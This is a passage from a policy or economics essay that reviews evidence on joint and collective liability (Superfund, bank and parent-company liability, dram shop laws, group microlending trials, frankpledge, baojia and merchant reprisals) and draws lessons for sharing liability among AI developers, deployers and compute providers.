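Superfund, the federal program created in 1980 to clean up toxic waste sites, is probably the largest experiment with joint liability. The Environmental Protection Agency can make companies that contributed to a badly contaminated site clean it up or pay for the work. Liability is strict and, where the harm is indivisible, joint and several. Much of the money pays to clean up waste that companies dumped before the law existed. Liability imposed afterward could not have deterred that dumping, so for this waste Superfund only shifts the cost of cleanup.

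It could still make companies more careful with new waste. Because the federal law took effect everywhere at once, Anna Alberini and David Austin studied the states' own versions, which cover less urgent sites. Twenty-seven states had strict liability under these laws in 1987 and 40 had it by 1995, while the rest required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared the number of people injured in chemical spills, and their answer changed completely with the method:

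| How they compared the states | Injuries under strict liability, relative to negligence |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for industry, population and similar factors | More than twice as many |
| Allowing for lasting differences between states | About 40 percent more |
| Allowing for states' reasons for adopting strict liability | About half as many |

States that had suffered many spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison between states makes the law look harmful. The third method corrects for this by estimating how likely each state was to adopt the law and using that estimate in place of whether the state actually adopted it. This correction is reasonable, but it relies on the other factors in the model being right, and the usual formula for its margin of error failed to produce an answer. In a separate calculation covering only states with strict liability,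 injuries fell by roughly 10 percent over five years, a smaller effect than the table suggests.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), the published version, also concluded that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe. But in states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. This fits the theory that a firm with few assets ignores damages it can't pay. It may also mean that small firms had taken over the more dangerous work, without necessarily growing in number.

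These studies are better evidence for deterrence than for monitoring. Thirty-four of the 40 states with strict liability in 1995 also had joint and several liability, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each rule. Alberini and Austin also did not observe whether companies inspected one another. If large companies had used their money and expertise to supervise small ones, the small companies might have done better under these laws than they did.

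Joint liability has had a clearer effect on how much the government recovers. The government can collect everything by winning against just one solvent company. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases*, Chang and Sigman (2014) studied federal cases and found that joint liability substantially increased the amount recovered. In *Incentives to Settle Under Joint and Several Liability*, they found no sign that it discourages settlement, as critics had feared, and some evidence that it encourages it.

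The extra recovery can also discourage sales of contaminated land. Suppose a site needs a $10 million cleanup and the government has an even chance of winning against the owner, who therefore expects to pay $5 million. If the owner sells, the buyer becomes a second defendant. If the government has an independent even chance against each company, it has a 75 percent chance of collecting the $10 million, and the two together expect to pay $7.5 million. The sale adds $2.5 million to their expected costs, so they won't go through with it if it is worth less than that to them.

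Joint liability seems to have worsened the problem of vacant, possibly contaminated industrial land in American cities. In *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, Sigman (2010) compared cities under different state laws and found that joint and several liability lowered industrial land prices and raised vacancy rates in central cities. Prices did not fall enough to keep the land in use.

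Chang and Sigman point out in *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields* that the same distortion can affect any decision that changes the number of defendants. It would also affect a wealthy cloud company's decision about whether to host a small developer's model. The company might be better at spotting misuse than whoever hosts the model instead, but hosting it would give future victims another defendant to sue. Joint liability could therefore discourage some of the companies best able to monitor for misuse from serving the riskiest customers.

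Superfund also became notorious for legal bills. In *Superfund and Transaction Costs*, Acton and Dixon (1992) of the RAND Corporation estimated that legal fees and other transaction costs made up 88 percent of insurers' spending on Superfund claims, compared with 21 percent for five very large industrial companies. Neither figure isolates disputes between defendants, and much of the insurers' money went on coverage disputes with their own customers. A large company that accepts responsibility can spend most of its money on cleanup, while an insurer several steps away from the waste has more to gain from contesting the bill. After an AI-assisted attack, a chip owner or an insurer would have similar reasons to contest liability.

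### Lenders and parent companies

Some parties never handle the waste but have power over the company that does. A bank, for example, can refuse the company a loan or attach safety conditions to it, so a bank is a fair comparison for a compute provider.

The economist Rohan Pitchford argued in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) that making banks fully liable for their borrowers' accidents could cause more accidents. For example, a waste company might have $10 million of its own and a 10 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. If the bank must pay the $90 million that the company can't, the bank expects to lose $9 million, which it must recover through higher interest. An accident would leave the company with nothing, so the bank can collect that interest only when there is no accident, and it has to charge $10 million to break even. The company then loses $10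 million whether or not an accident happens, so it has no financial reason to prevent one.

Pitchford's argument assumes that the bank can't tell how careful the company is. If it can, it may offer a cheaper loan to a company that installs better equipment, and liability then encourages monitoring. A compute provider that could see only how many chips a customer used would be more like Pitchford's bank, and could do little except raise its prices for everyone.

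American banks faced this problem around 1990. In *United States v. Fleet Factors*, a federal appeals court considered a company that had lent money to a cloth printer in Georgia that later failed. The court reasoned that a lender could be liable under Superfund if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower handled its waste. Many banks began to require environmental inspections before lending. They also became wary of lending to whole trades, such as gas stations and dry cleaners, and complained to Congress. In 1996 Congress protected lenders that do not take part in managing the borrower, even if they could have influenced its management.

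Liability led to both inspections and refused loans, at least by the banks' own account, but its effect on pollution is much less clear. Refusing a loan doesn't prevent pollution if the borrower finds another lender, and the same problem arises when an AI developer turns a customer away.

The 1996 compromise also gave banks a reason to stay out of a careless borrower's waste operations, since a bank that tried to run them could lose its protection. The ARCH Act's exemption for compute providers has a similar weakness. A cloud company that insisted on changes to a tenant's safeguards might worry that it had shaped the model enough to lose the exemption. A sensible version of the bill would state that setting safety conditions doesn't count as shaping the model.

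The evidence on parent companies is firmer. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent liable under Superfund for pollution by its subsidiary. A parent was generally liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself or abused the legal separation between the two companies. Ownership and ordinary oversight were not enough. Some lower courts had been much readier to hold parents liable, so the ruling increased protection for some parents far more than for others.

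Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parents had gained liability protection, compared with subsidiaries whose parents had not. The subsidiaries with protected parents appear to have invested less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, and they had not increased production.

This is the best evidence here that liability can make one company restrain another. Parents that might have to pay seem to have spent money on reducing their subsidiaries' pollution, and to have spent less once that risk had gone. The emissions figures come from the companies' own reports to the EPA, and they measure routine pollution, not disasters. A more important limitation is that a parent can replace a subsidiary's managers, approve its budget and see its accounts. SpaceX has that kind of power over Cursor,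 but Moonshot never had it, even though it supplied the model that Cursor built on.

### Bars and drunk drivers

The nearest well-studied parallel to catastrophic misuse is a bar's customer getting drunk and killing someone while driving. In many American states, *dram shop* laws let the victims sue the bar, typically if it served someone who was visibly drunk or underage. The driver is liable too but often can't pay, so these laws also give victims a solvent defendant.

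*Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 11 studies of dram shop liability laws and found a median reduction of 6.4 percent in deaths from alcohol-related crashes. If the laws had only moved the cost from victims to bars, the number of deaths should not have changed. But most of the studies compared states or years, and states that allow suits against bars may also be stricter with drunk drivers in ways that are hard to measure.

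Texas is a useful case because the threat of liability arrived suddenly, through lawsuits. *Effects of Alcoholic Beverage Server Liability on Traffic Crash Injuries* (Wagenaar and Holder, 1991) tracked single-vehicle nighttime crashes that caused injuries, a common proxy for drunk driving. These crashes fell by 6.5 percent after victims filed a prominent suit against a bar in 1983, and by a further 5.3 percent after another suit in 1984. The study adjusted for other policies and wider trends, but data from a single state in a period of growing concern about drunk driving can't establish that the suits caused the decline. The timing at least suggests that bars reacted to the prospect of being sued, well before most of them had paid any damages.

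The likely explanation is that bars served drunk customers less often, which would mean they were monitoring the people who do the harm rather than other businesses. Crash figures can't confirm this. They also don't show whether beer distributors or landlords pressured careless bars, which would be closer to peer monitoring along a supply chain.

A deployer that handles each request on its own servers is in roughly the position of a bartender. It can notice warning signs and stop serving a customer, and it can train its staff and software to do the same. But a drunk customer usually shows it and is not trying to hurt anyone, whereas a competent attacker will try to look like an ordinary user. Bars, insurers and courts can also learn from experience which precautions work, because drunk driving is much more common than catastrophic misuse. A supplier further up the chain, such as a compute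 provider or the publisher of an open-weight model, is more like the brewery, which dram shop laws generally do not hold liable.

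## Peer monitoring in group lending

A bar can refuse a customer and a parent company can replace a subsidiary's managers, but rival AI companies have no such power over each other. Group lending better tests whether equals will monitor each other when they share a debt. Since the 1970s, many lenders have made small groups of poor borrowers liable for each other's loans. Randomized trials in the Philippines and Mongolia found that shared liability made no difference to default rates, while a less rigorous study in India found that it greatly improved repayment.

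### How a group loan works

Green Bank, a rural bank in the Philippines, offered a fairly typical version of group lending, according to *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014). Its borrowers were women with small businesses. Five women from the same village formed a group, and several groups made up a center of 15 to 30 women. Each woman took out her own loan, at first roughly $18 to $90, and signed as a guarantor for the others. The whole center met weekly to pay installments.

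If one woman in a group of five couldn't pay, the other four had to cover her installment, and if they failed, the rest of the center had to. A woman who repaid on time could get a larger loan next time. In the strictest form of the contract, everyone in the group loses access to further loans if one debt goes unpaid.

The borrowers had no property to pledge, and the bank had only a rough idea of who was reliable. Their neighbors presumably knew more. Joint liability gives the neighbors a reason to use what they know, in at least four ways.

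### What a group can do that a bank can't

Suppose two neighbors, Asha and Meena, each borrow $100 and owe $120. Each can choose a safe project, which has a 90 percent chance of bringing in $260, or a risky one, which has a 60 percent chance of bringing in $350. A failed project brings in nothing. The risky project earns less on average ($210 against $234), but a borrower who owes only her own debt prefers it, because the lender bears the loss when it fails. Under joint liability, a borrower who succeeds also pays her neighbor's debt if the neighbor fails. The table gives Asha's average gain in dollars.

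| Projects chosen | Asha owes only her own debt | Asha is jointly liable |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 126.00 | 115.20 |
| Asha risky, Meena safe | 138.00 | 130.80 |
| Asha safe, Meena risky | 126.00 | 82.80 |
| Both risky | 138.00 | 109.20 |

Joint liability makes both women better off with two safe projects than with two risky ones. Each would still gain by quietly switching to the risky project, so the contract alone doesn't solve the problem. But Meena's switch would now cost Asha $32.40, so Asha should be willing to put in effort worth up to that much to prevent it. Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1990 that such monitoring can lead borrowers to make safer investments, which lets the lender charge less interest. At about the same time, Hal Varian and others studied the related question of when it is worthwhile to contract with a whole group so that its members make agreements among themselves.

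Joint liability can also affect who borrows together. Suppose some women are riskier borrowers and can't change that. Having a risky partner instead of a safe one costs a safe borrower the same $32.40. A risky borrower gains only $21.60 from having a safe partner, because she often fails and then pays nobody's debt. She can't offer a safe borrower enough to make up for the loss, so safe borrowers pair with each other and risky borrowers have to do the same. Maitreesh Ghatak developed this argument around 2000. It works only if neighbors can tell who is risky.

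A third problem is that a borrower may have the money but prefer to keep it. If another loan is worth only $100 to Asha, she does better by keeping the $120 she owes. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate pointed out in 1995 that a borrower's neighbors can punish her in ways that a bank can't, for instance by shunning her or no longer buying from her. If that would cost Asha another $30, she repays.

Finally, the group works as insurance. If both women choose safe projects and each repays the other's loan if her project fails, the lender goes unpaid only when both projects fail, which happens 1 percent of the time instead of 10. Neither woman has become more careful, so a high repayment rate is weak evidence that borrowers are monitoring each other. Likewise, if a group of AI firms always paid its victims in full, that would be weak evidence that the firms were monitoring each other.

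### How a whole group defaults

Besley and Coate also showed how joint liability can backfire. Suppose another loan is worth $150 to each woman. If Asha were liable only for her own loan, she would repay the $120 she owes to get it. Under joint liability, if Meena's project fails, Asha has to pay $240 to keep her access to credit, so she does better to pay nothing. The lender then loses the $120 that Asha would have repaid if the loans had been separate.

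If both projects are safe and the neighbors impose no penalties, both projects succeed 81 percent of the time, and the lender is repaid only when they do. It collects an average of $97.20 per loan under joint liability, compared with $108 from separate loans. If another loan were worth more than $240 to Asha, she would cover for Meena, and the lender would collect an average of $118.80. Joint liability can therefore raise or lower repayment, depending on how the shared debt compares with what the borrowers gain by staying in the group.

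### Trials in the Philippines and Mongolia

In 2004 and 2005 Green Bank dropped joint liability in 80 randomly chosen centers out of 169 on the island of Leyte. It kept the weekly meetings and nearly all the other terms. The women didn't know they were part of an experiment. Researchers often saw groups clap when they heard that joint liability was ending.

Default did not rise over nearly three years after the bank stopped making borrowers liable for each other. Giné and Karlan estimate that the share of a loan still unpaid at its due date changed by −0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.2, so a large increase is very unlikely. They also found that borrowers whose loans began before the change but fell due afterward repaid as well as before. These borrowers had joined under joint liability, so the change could have weakened only monitoring and pressure among them.

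The women did seem to monitor each other less. In the converted centers they were worse at reporting how many payments other members had missed, and newer members were also worse at predicting who would miss one next. This could be partly because a missed payment was easier to forget once nobody else had to cover it. Borrowers with few social ties in their center did repay less well after the change than similar borrowers who were still jointly liable.

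The converted centers also grew by almost three borrowers on average and were less likely to close. Their new members reported less difficulty paying than new members of the other centers, which suggests that some reliable women had stayed away because they didn't want to pay for others.

A second trial covered 124 villages that were new to the bank. It assigned some to joint liability, some to individual liability, and the rest to joint liability for the first loan only. Default again didn't differ among the three arrangements. But the bank opened centers in only 68 of the villages, and its staff were reluctant to lend in some areas without guarantors. Where they made individual loans, they spent about 90 minutes more a week per center on meetings and collections. That figure comes from only 44 centers, but it suggests that bank staff took over some of the work that borrower groups did under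 joint liability.

The trial in Mongolia had no weekly meetings, which could have made group and individual loans harder to compare. Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2011), in *Group Lending or Individual Lending?*, followed 1,148 poor women in 40 villages. The lender, XacBank, offered group loans in 15 villages, individual loans in 15 and neither in 10. Just over half of the women offered loans took one. The researchers counted a borrower as in default if she was at least 90 days late, and found no difference in default rates between group and individual loans.

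Group loans did seem to affect how women used the money. Women in the group-lending villages became 10 percentage points more likely to own a business than women in villages without the program, and over time they gave less to their friends. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that the group kept members from spending their loans on things other than a business. If so, peers can influence each other's decisions without affecting repayment, the outcome that matters most to the lender.

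### The improvement in India

Saath, a nonprofit lender in Ahmedabad, made the opposite change to Green Bank's. From November 2007 it offered only group loans, but borrowers with individual loans kept them until they had paid them off. Because these loans ended at different times, *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2012) compares borrowers who had already switched with those who would switch later. It covers 276 borrowers and their 748 loans.

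Borrowers missed almost 20 percent of monthly payments on individual loans and 0.1 percent on group loans. After adjusting for differences between borrowers and between months, Carpena and colleagues estimated the improvement at 11.2 percentage points. The same borrowers became about 20 percentage points less likely to miss a compulsory savings deposit.

Joint liability was only one of several changes. The interest rate rose from 18 to 24 percent, the average loan grew from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees, and a group leader now collected the payments. The higher interest rate should have made repayment harder, but the promise of another large loan may have made borrowers more eager to repay. If someone missed a payment, a Saath officer gathered the group and collected the money from the others. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from friends insuring one another by covering missed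 payments, although that wouldn't explain the more regular savings.

The sample is also unusual, because almost 80 percent of the borrowers who finished an individual loan and could have taken a group loan did not. The study compares each remaining borrower with her own earlier record, so it isn't simply comparing good borrowers with bad ones. But joint liability might have worked worst for the borrowers who left, and a law that imposed it on a whole industry would also have to work for the firms least suited to it.

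Later Indian studies compared two loans held by the same person. Agarwal, Tantri and Vishen (2019), in *Do Social Ties Trump Collateral in Determining Loan Performance?*, studied borrowers with payments due on a group loan and an individual loan on the same day. The group loans performed better by 10.1 percentage points, even though the individual loans were backed by collateral. This comparison rules out differences between borrowers as an explanation, but it mostly shows which debt people pay first when they are short of money. Borrowers with only group loans might not repay any more in total.

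### Why the results differ

The lenders differed most in how they enforced individual loans. Joint liability did much less to raise repayment at a bank that already recovered its individual loans.

| Lender | Size of group | What supported repayment of individual loans | Effect of joint liability on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank, Philippines | 5, within a larger center | Weekly public meetings, pressure from bank staff and larger future loans | None found |
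| XacBank, Mongolia | About 7 to 15 | Collateral on 91 percent of loans and better terms on future loans | None found |
| Saath, India | 3 to 6 | Guarantors whose savings Saath never seized, and refusal of future loans | 11.2 points fewer missed payments |

Borrowers at Green Bank had, on average, only about 0.2 percent of a loan unpaid at its due date, so repayment could hardly have improved. Social pressure could also continue at the weekly meetings after the legal duty ended. A woman who paid late still did so in front of neighbors she might one day need to borrow from.

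The lenders also differed in how strictly they enforced joint liability. Green Bank kept lending to members in good standing when others in their group were in default, and Giné and Karlan knew of no lender of this kind that did otherwise. Dropping the rule therefore removed less liability than the contract suggests. Saath's officers made the group pay on the spot. AI companies would presumably also respond to what they expected courts to collect, whatever the statute allowed.

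Giné and Karlan offer another explanation, that joint liability may matter only in extreme circumstances and that too few of those occurred in three years to affect the averages. The Philippine trials show that a lender can do without joint liability in ordinary times, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

### Experiments on risk and monitoring

Repayment records don't show why people repay, so economists have also run investment games in which they control what players know about each other. Xavier Giné, Pamela Jakiela, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Morduch ran such games at a market in Peru. According to a summary by Attanasio and colleagues, joint liability made players take more risk, at least when they knew how their partners were investing. The effect reversed when players could choose their partners, because cautious people then grouped together.

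Greg Fischer ran similar experiments with microfinance clients in India. When players knew little about each other's choices, joint liability again led to riskier investments, since a partner would help pay for a failure. Requiring partners to approve each other's projects in advance reduced this risk-taking by giving players a way to stop bad investments, which shared liability alone did not do.

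Peers can also monitor too much. In *Pay, peek, punish?* (2014), microcredit borrowers in rural India played a repayment game in which they could look up a partner's returns or punish her. They repaid more than 90 percent of the time, but the rate of excessive monitoring and punishment was around 85 percent. A high repayment rate shows that the lender gets its money, but it doesn't measure the burden on borrowers of monitoring and punishing each other.

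*Referrals*, a field experiment in consumer credit, tried to separate peers' ability to pick good borrowers from their ability to pressure borrowers to repay. It found large effects from pressure and no evidence that peers had picked better borrowers, although the estimate for selection was imprecise. Together with the results from Peru, this suggests that people can choose safe partners when they expect to pay for their defaults, but may not do so in every market.

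### Default that spreads

On March 9, 2006, a senior official in the Krishna district of Andhra Pradesh, India, told people to stop repaying their microloans, accusing the lenders of charging high interest rates and using unethical collection methods. Within two days every borrower had stopped. Breza's *Peer Effects and Loan Repayment* uses records from Spandana, one of the largest lenders there, to study what roughly 115,000 of these borrowers, all women, did next.

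Spandana publicly gave up joint liability after the crisis but still promised new loans to anyone who repaid. By November 2009 it had recovered about 45 percent of the money. In many centers either everyone had repaid or nobody had, which looks like default spreading from one neighbor to the next. But women in the same center also shared a loan officer and a local economy, so they might have made the same choice without influencing each other.

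Breza separated the two explanations by using the timing of the loans. A Spandana loan ran for 50 weeks, and a borrower who finished it could get another. When the crisis came, a woman in week 48 owed little and could soon get a new loan, while a woman in week 3 still owed nearly the full amount. More than 60 percent of borrowers near the end of a loan eventually repaid, compared with less than 20 percent of those near the beginning. Breza could therefore compare similar women whose neighbors happened to have strong or weak reasons to repay.

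If all of a woman's peers in her center repaid, she was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to repay. The simple correlation was 64 points, so shared circumstances explained most of the clustering in repayment. The peer influence was mainly helpful, with women who repaid drawing others out of default. Breza estimates that these peer effects raised the lender's revenue by about 10 percent.

This doesn't show that joint liability works, because Spandana had suspended it. When her neighbors resumed repaying, a woman could do the same without having to pay their debts. If she had been liable for those still refusing, she might have stayed in default too.

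Another Indian crisis suggests that this danger is real. After a Muslim organization issued a fatwa telling Muslims to default on their microloans, Giné and two other researchers examined people who had loans through more than one group. Giné and Karlan report that these borrowers tended to default on loans from groups with more Muslim members, where they would have had to cover more of other people's debt. Either everyone repaid or nobody did in 80 percent of the groups, but in only 20 percent of neighborhoods. Ordinary social pressure alone should have produced a similar pattern in both, so joint liability itself probably led some borrowers to default who were willing to repay.

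The evidence from economic shocks is less clear. In November 2016 the Indian government canceled 86 percent of the country's cash overnight. Arzi Adbi, Matthew Lee and Jasjit Singh studied the effect on about two million borrowers. Their summary, *Leveraging social capital in low-income communities has benefits but also hidden dangers* (2025), reports that the default rate rose from 2 percent to more than 40 percent, with defaults concentrated in certain centers. They attribute part of this to social relationships, and interviews with borrowers and loan officers support that explanation. But clustering alone is weak evidence of social influence, as the Krishna data showed, because neighbors who depend on the same cash economy run out of money together.

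During the Covid-19 crisis, by contrast, group loans held up better. In *Does Social Capital Positively Influence Loan Performance Even During a Crisis?* (2021), Agarwal, Tantri and Vishen again compared loans held by the same person and found that late payment was 35 percent less common on the group loan. A pandemic hits people at different times and to different degrees, so partners may still have been able to help each other, whereas after the fatwa everyone could see that some members were not going to pay.

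Shame may also deter borrowers less once enough others default. Li, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Shame shared is shame halved*, studied unsecured loans whose lenders told a borrower's acquaintances when she failed to pay. Each additional peer who had already defaulted made a borrower 41 percent more likely to default. Nobody was liable for anyone else's loan, so the effect came from the example of others and perhaps from default seeming less embarrassing.

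### When joint liability improved repayment

Joint liability has worked best in small groups of people who chose each other, could easily see what the others were doing, expected to borrow again, and owed fairly little. No trial varied all of these conditions, so their relative importance is partly guesswork.

Small groups help because each member bears a larger share of the loss and so gains more from preventing it, just as each firm gains more from precautions when fewer firms share damages. In a group of eleven, ten women would share the $32.40 that Meena's risky project costs Asha, so each would spend less than $4 to prevent it. In Krishna, a woman's center had a clear influence on her, while her whole village had a much smaller and statistically insignificant one.

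The choice of partners also matters, as the experiment in Peru showed, but close friends don't always make the best ones. *The Effect of Social Capital on Group Loan Repayment* (2005) found that socially similar groups performed better, but data from Thailand linked stronger social ties to worse repayment, possibly because people hate to punish their friends and relatives. Saath didn't allow relatives in the same group. Two theoretical papers that Giné and Karlan cite predict that richer borrowers will prefer individual loans, because in a group they would keep paying for poorer partners.

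Neighbors who meet every week can observe each other with almost no extra effort. Empty shop shelves and missed installments are hard to hide in a village. Fischer's results suggest that when borrowers can't easily observe each other, joint liability can make things worse by insuring people whose choices nobody checks.

The prospect of another loan gives members a reason to keep repaying, as it did in Krishna, and to care whether the others repay. The lender can also carry out its threat to refuse that loan many times, at little cost, and long before anyone has lost much.

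Finally, the shared debt has to be small enough for the other members to cover, and smaller than what they gain by staying in good standing. Most of these loans were for a few hundred dollars or less, but members with small loans still often resent guaranteeing large ones. If the debt exceeds what members gain by staying, as the damages from an AI catastrophe easily could, even those who would have paid their own share have a reason to default.

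## Collective punishment in history and in the laboratory

The women in a lending group agree to guarantee one another's loans. Governments have often imposed similar duties on people without their consent, for instance by fining a district for a robbery or demolishing the home of a bomber's family. Such punishments sometimes lead groups to restrain their members, but they can also lead groups to protect the offender or fight the authority.

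### When the group knows more than the state

In 2003, the American law professor Daryl Levinson published one of the best-known modern defenses of collective punishment. He argued that a state may have reason to punish people it doesn't consider guilty because they are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals" (quoted in *Collective sanctions widely realized*). For example, relatives or colleagues may already know things that would take the police months to find out.

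*Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) distinguishes three ways collective punishment could work. Group members may police each other, they may tell the authorities what they know, or a would-be offender may hold back to spare the others.

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a California malpractice case, a patient had been injured during an operation but could not tell which member of the medical team was at fault. The court let him hold several of them liable together. They presumably knew who was responsible, and the law professor Saul Levmore suggested threatening each of them with more than the full damages unless they identified the culprit. The culprit would then have a reason to confess, but if nobody talked, innocent people would pay a great deal.

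In *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty* (2004; published as a journal article in 2007), Miceli and Segerson worked out when punishing a whole group is better than punishing one suspect. In their model, a single offender hides among innocent people, and the authority can either fine everyone or punish one suspect, who may be innocent.

Suppose one of five firms has broken the law, and the authority wants any firm considering this to expect a loss of $10 million.

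| Method | Fine on each firm punished | What innocent firms pay on average, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine all five | $10 million | $40 million |
| Fine one at random | $50 million | $40 million |
| Investigate, with a 60 percent chance of finding the culprit, and fine the suspect | $16.7 million | $6.7 million |

Fining all five firms $10 million each deters no better than fining one at random $50 million, and it costs the innocent firms just as much on average. An investigation deters equally well at much less cost to the innocent, so it is the best choice unless it is very expensive. Miceli and Segerson conclude that group punishment is never better for deterrence. However, the random fine works only if a single firm can pay $50 million. If no firm had more than $10 million, fining all five would deter five times as strongly as fining one at random. This matters for catastrophes that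 would bankrupt any one company.

Group punishment can be better when the goal is fairness, which in this model means giving the culprit a punishment that fits the offense. Suppose society values a $10 million fine on the culprit at $10 million, and counts each dollar taken from an innocent firm as a loss of 20 cents. Fining all five firms is worth $2 million, and fining one at random only $0.4 million. The investigation is worth $5.2 million before its cost, so fining everyone is better if investigating costs more than $3.2 million. Miceli and Segerson think this explains why collective punishment was common in ancient societies, which had no police and saw punishment largely as revenge.

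In the basic model, innocent members can't do anything to prevent the offense, so the model leaves out the main argument for collective liability. In an extension, the threat of a group fine makes members more likely to hand over the offender, which makes group punishment more attractive. But Miceli and Segerson warn that members who want to avoid a fine have a reason to hand over somebody, whether or not that person is guilty.

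*Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023) adds that the enforcer chooses how large a group to punish, and finds that enforcers often act out of self-interest or bigotry. A legislature writing a shared liability rule for AI would face a milder form of this problem, since every company would lobby to be left out of the group.

### Enforcing the rule or resisting it

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn studied how group members treat each other when an authority punishes all of them for one member's offense. In models he published starting in 1988, members may pressure each other to obey the rule, or they may unite against the authority and punish anyone who cooperates with it.

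Suppose five firms each save $1 million a year by ignoring a safety rule, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance each year of catching them and fining them all. If the fine is $5 million each, a firm expects to lose only $500,000, so none of them has a reason to enforce the rule. If the fine is $50 million each, a firm expects to lose $5 million, so it is worth spending $1 million to comply and perhaps $200,000 to check on the others. But if lobbying or hiding evidence could defeat the rule for $500,000 each, the firms would do that instead. A larger fine wouldn't change their choice, because it would increase the incentives to comply and to resist equally.

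In Heckathorn's models, the outcome depends on how severe the outside punishment is, how united the group is, how hard it is for members to control each other, and how far the authority also punishes individuals. Obedience is more stable when punishment is severe and members can easily control each other. Unity can help or hinder the authority, because a group that can make its members follow a rule can also make them stay silent. Many groups reach obedience through what Heckathorn called hypocritical compliance, in which members break the rule themselves while pressing others to keep it.

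Heckathorn concluded that very small groups police themselves best. But in his equations, the best group size grows as the chance of detection falls, especially below 10 percent. A catastrophe that might happen once in several decades falls well within that range, so a very small pool of AI firms would not necessarily be best.

Competition makes peer pressure harder to predict. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* finds in computer simulations that peer pressure often supports the common good but can also work against it. The outcome depends on how valuable the rewards for contributing are, how far members compete for them, and how strongly members influence each other. AI developers compete for customers and staff, so rivals might press a developer that set a costly safety standard to drop it.

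### English villages and Chinese households

Medieval England had no professional police, and its kings made ordinary people answer for each other's crimes. Under *frankpledge*, which was in place by the twelfth century, most men over 12 in the south and midlands belonged to a tithing, typically a group of about ten. If one of them committed a crime, the others had to bring him to court or pay a fine. Sheriffs and local lords regularly checked that every man who should be in a tithing was in one.

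Court records list many of these fines, but also a great many suspects who fled, so the threat of a fine often failed to produce the offender. Historians can only infer whether frankpledge prevented crime, because nobody recorded crime rates in otherwise similar villages with and without it. Frankpledge lost its importance for policing in the later Middle Ages, when constables and justices of the peace took over much of the work, although some manors kept lists of their tithings long afterward.

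The Norman kings also fined a district, called a *hundred*, when someone killed a Norman there and the residents did not produce the killer. The hundred could avoid the fine by proving that the victim was English. Residents therefore had a reason to investigate the victim's ancestry, which did not help catch the killer. Parliament abolished this fine in 1340.

Hundreds were liable for robberies for much longer. Miceli and Segerson cite the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that residents had to raise the alarm and chase the robber, and owed the victim his losses if they failed to find him. The Statute of Winchester of 1285 gave them 40 days. To keep robbers from hiding near main roads, it also made landowners clear the brush for 200 feet on either side, a precaution the government could check by looking.

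The rule gave victims a reason to invent robberies or to be careless with their money. A statute of 1585 required a victim to swear before a justice whether he knew the robbers. It also required neighboring hundreds that had failed to join the chase to pay half the damages, an early attempt to make liability depend on conduct. Parliament ended the liability for robberies in 1827 but kept a similar liability for damage by rioters, which English police authorities still have to compensate.

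China's *baojia* system applied the same idea to households. The reformer Wang Anshi introduced it in the 1070s for policing and local defense, drawing on much older practices. The Qing dynasty (1644–1912) grouped households into units of ten, then a hundred, then a *bao* of about a thousand. Each household posted a list of its members, and officials could punish neighbors who had concealed a crime.

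The historian Kung-chuan Hsiao judged that baojia seldom worked as intended in the nineteenth century. The registers were often inaccurate, and headmen had little status and good reason to fear revenge from the people they reported. Historians generally consider the version that Japan's colonial government ran in Taiwan from 1898 to 1945 far more effective. A large police force closely supervised the headmen there. The contrast suggests that collective responsibility works better as an aid to strong policing than as a replacement for it, but Taiwan differed from Qing China in many other ways. The Nationalist government revived baojia on the mainland in the 1930s to fight the Communists, whose victory in 1949 ended it.

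Some collective punishments in history were not meant to make people monitor each other. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* argues that mutual monitoring explains the punishment of whole boards of magistrates, but only a small part of the city's other collective punishments.

### Merchants who paid for their townsmen

Medieval merchants are a closer comparison to companies, because the penalty they faced was commercial. Suppose a Florentine bought wool on credit in London and left without paying. The London authorities could ask Florence to make him pay. If Florence refused, they could seize the goods of any other Florentine in London.

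The economic historian Avner Greif calls this the community responsibility system. He argues that it let strangers trade on credit, because a seller needed to know only which town a buyer came from. The buyer's town wanted to protect its other merchants, so it had a reason to compensate the seller and then punish the buyer at home.

Charters, treaties and letters between towns document both the threats and the seizures. Greif's larger claim, that the system helped long-distance trade grow, is an inference he supports with a game-theory model. The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie disagrees, pointing out that merchants also relied on personal guarantees, pledges and courts, and that reprisals could disrupt the trade of innocent people.

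The end of the system is well documented in England. A statute of 1275 banned the seizure of an English merchant's goods for a debt that he neither owed nor had guaranteed, and a statute of 1283 gave creditors a faster way to collect from the actual debtor. Greif thinks the system declined across Europe partly because trade had grown. As towns got bigger, people could lie more easily about where they came from, and successful merchants with good reputations of their own gained little from guaranteeing strangers. Reliable borrowers in the Philippines seem to have avoided joint liability for a similar reason.

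### House demolitions and shelling

Modern conflicts provide better data, although the punishments are far more brutal than a fine. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor, 2015) studies Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses between 2000 and 2005. The army carried out 628 *punitive* demolitions, which destroyed or sealed the homes of suicide bombers and others it linked to attacks. It also carried out *precautionary* demolitions, mostly to clear land near borders, settlements and army posts, regardless of what the residents had done. The data cover 1,172 of these, all in 2004 and 2005.

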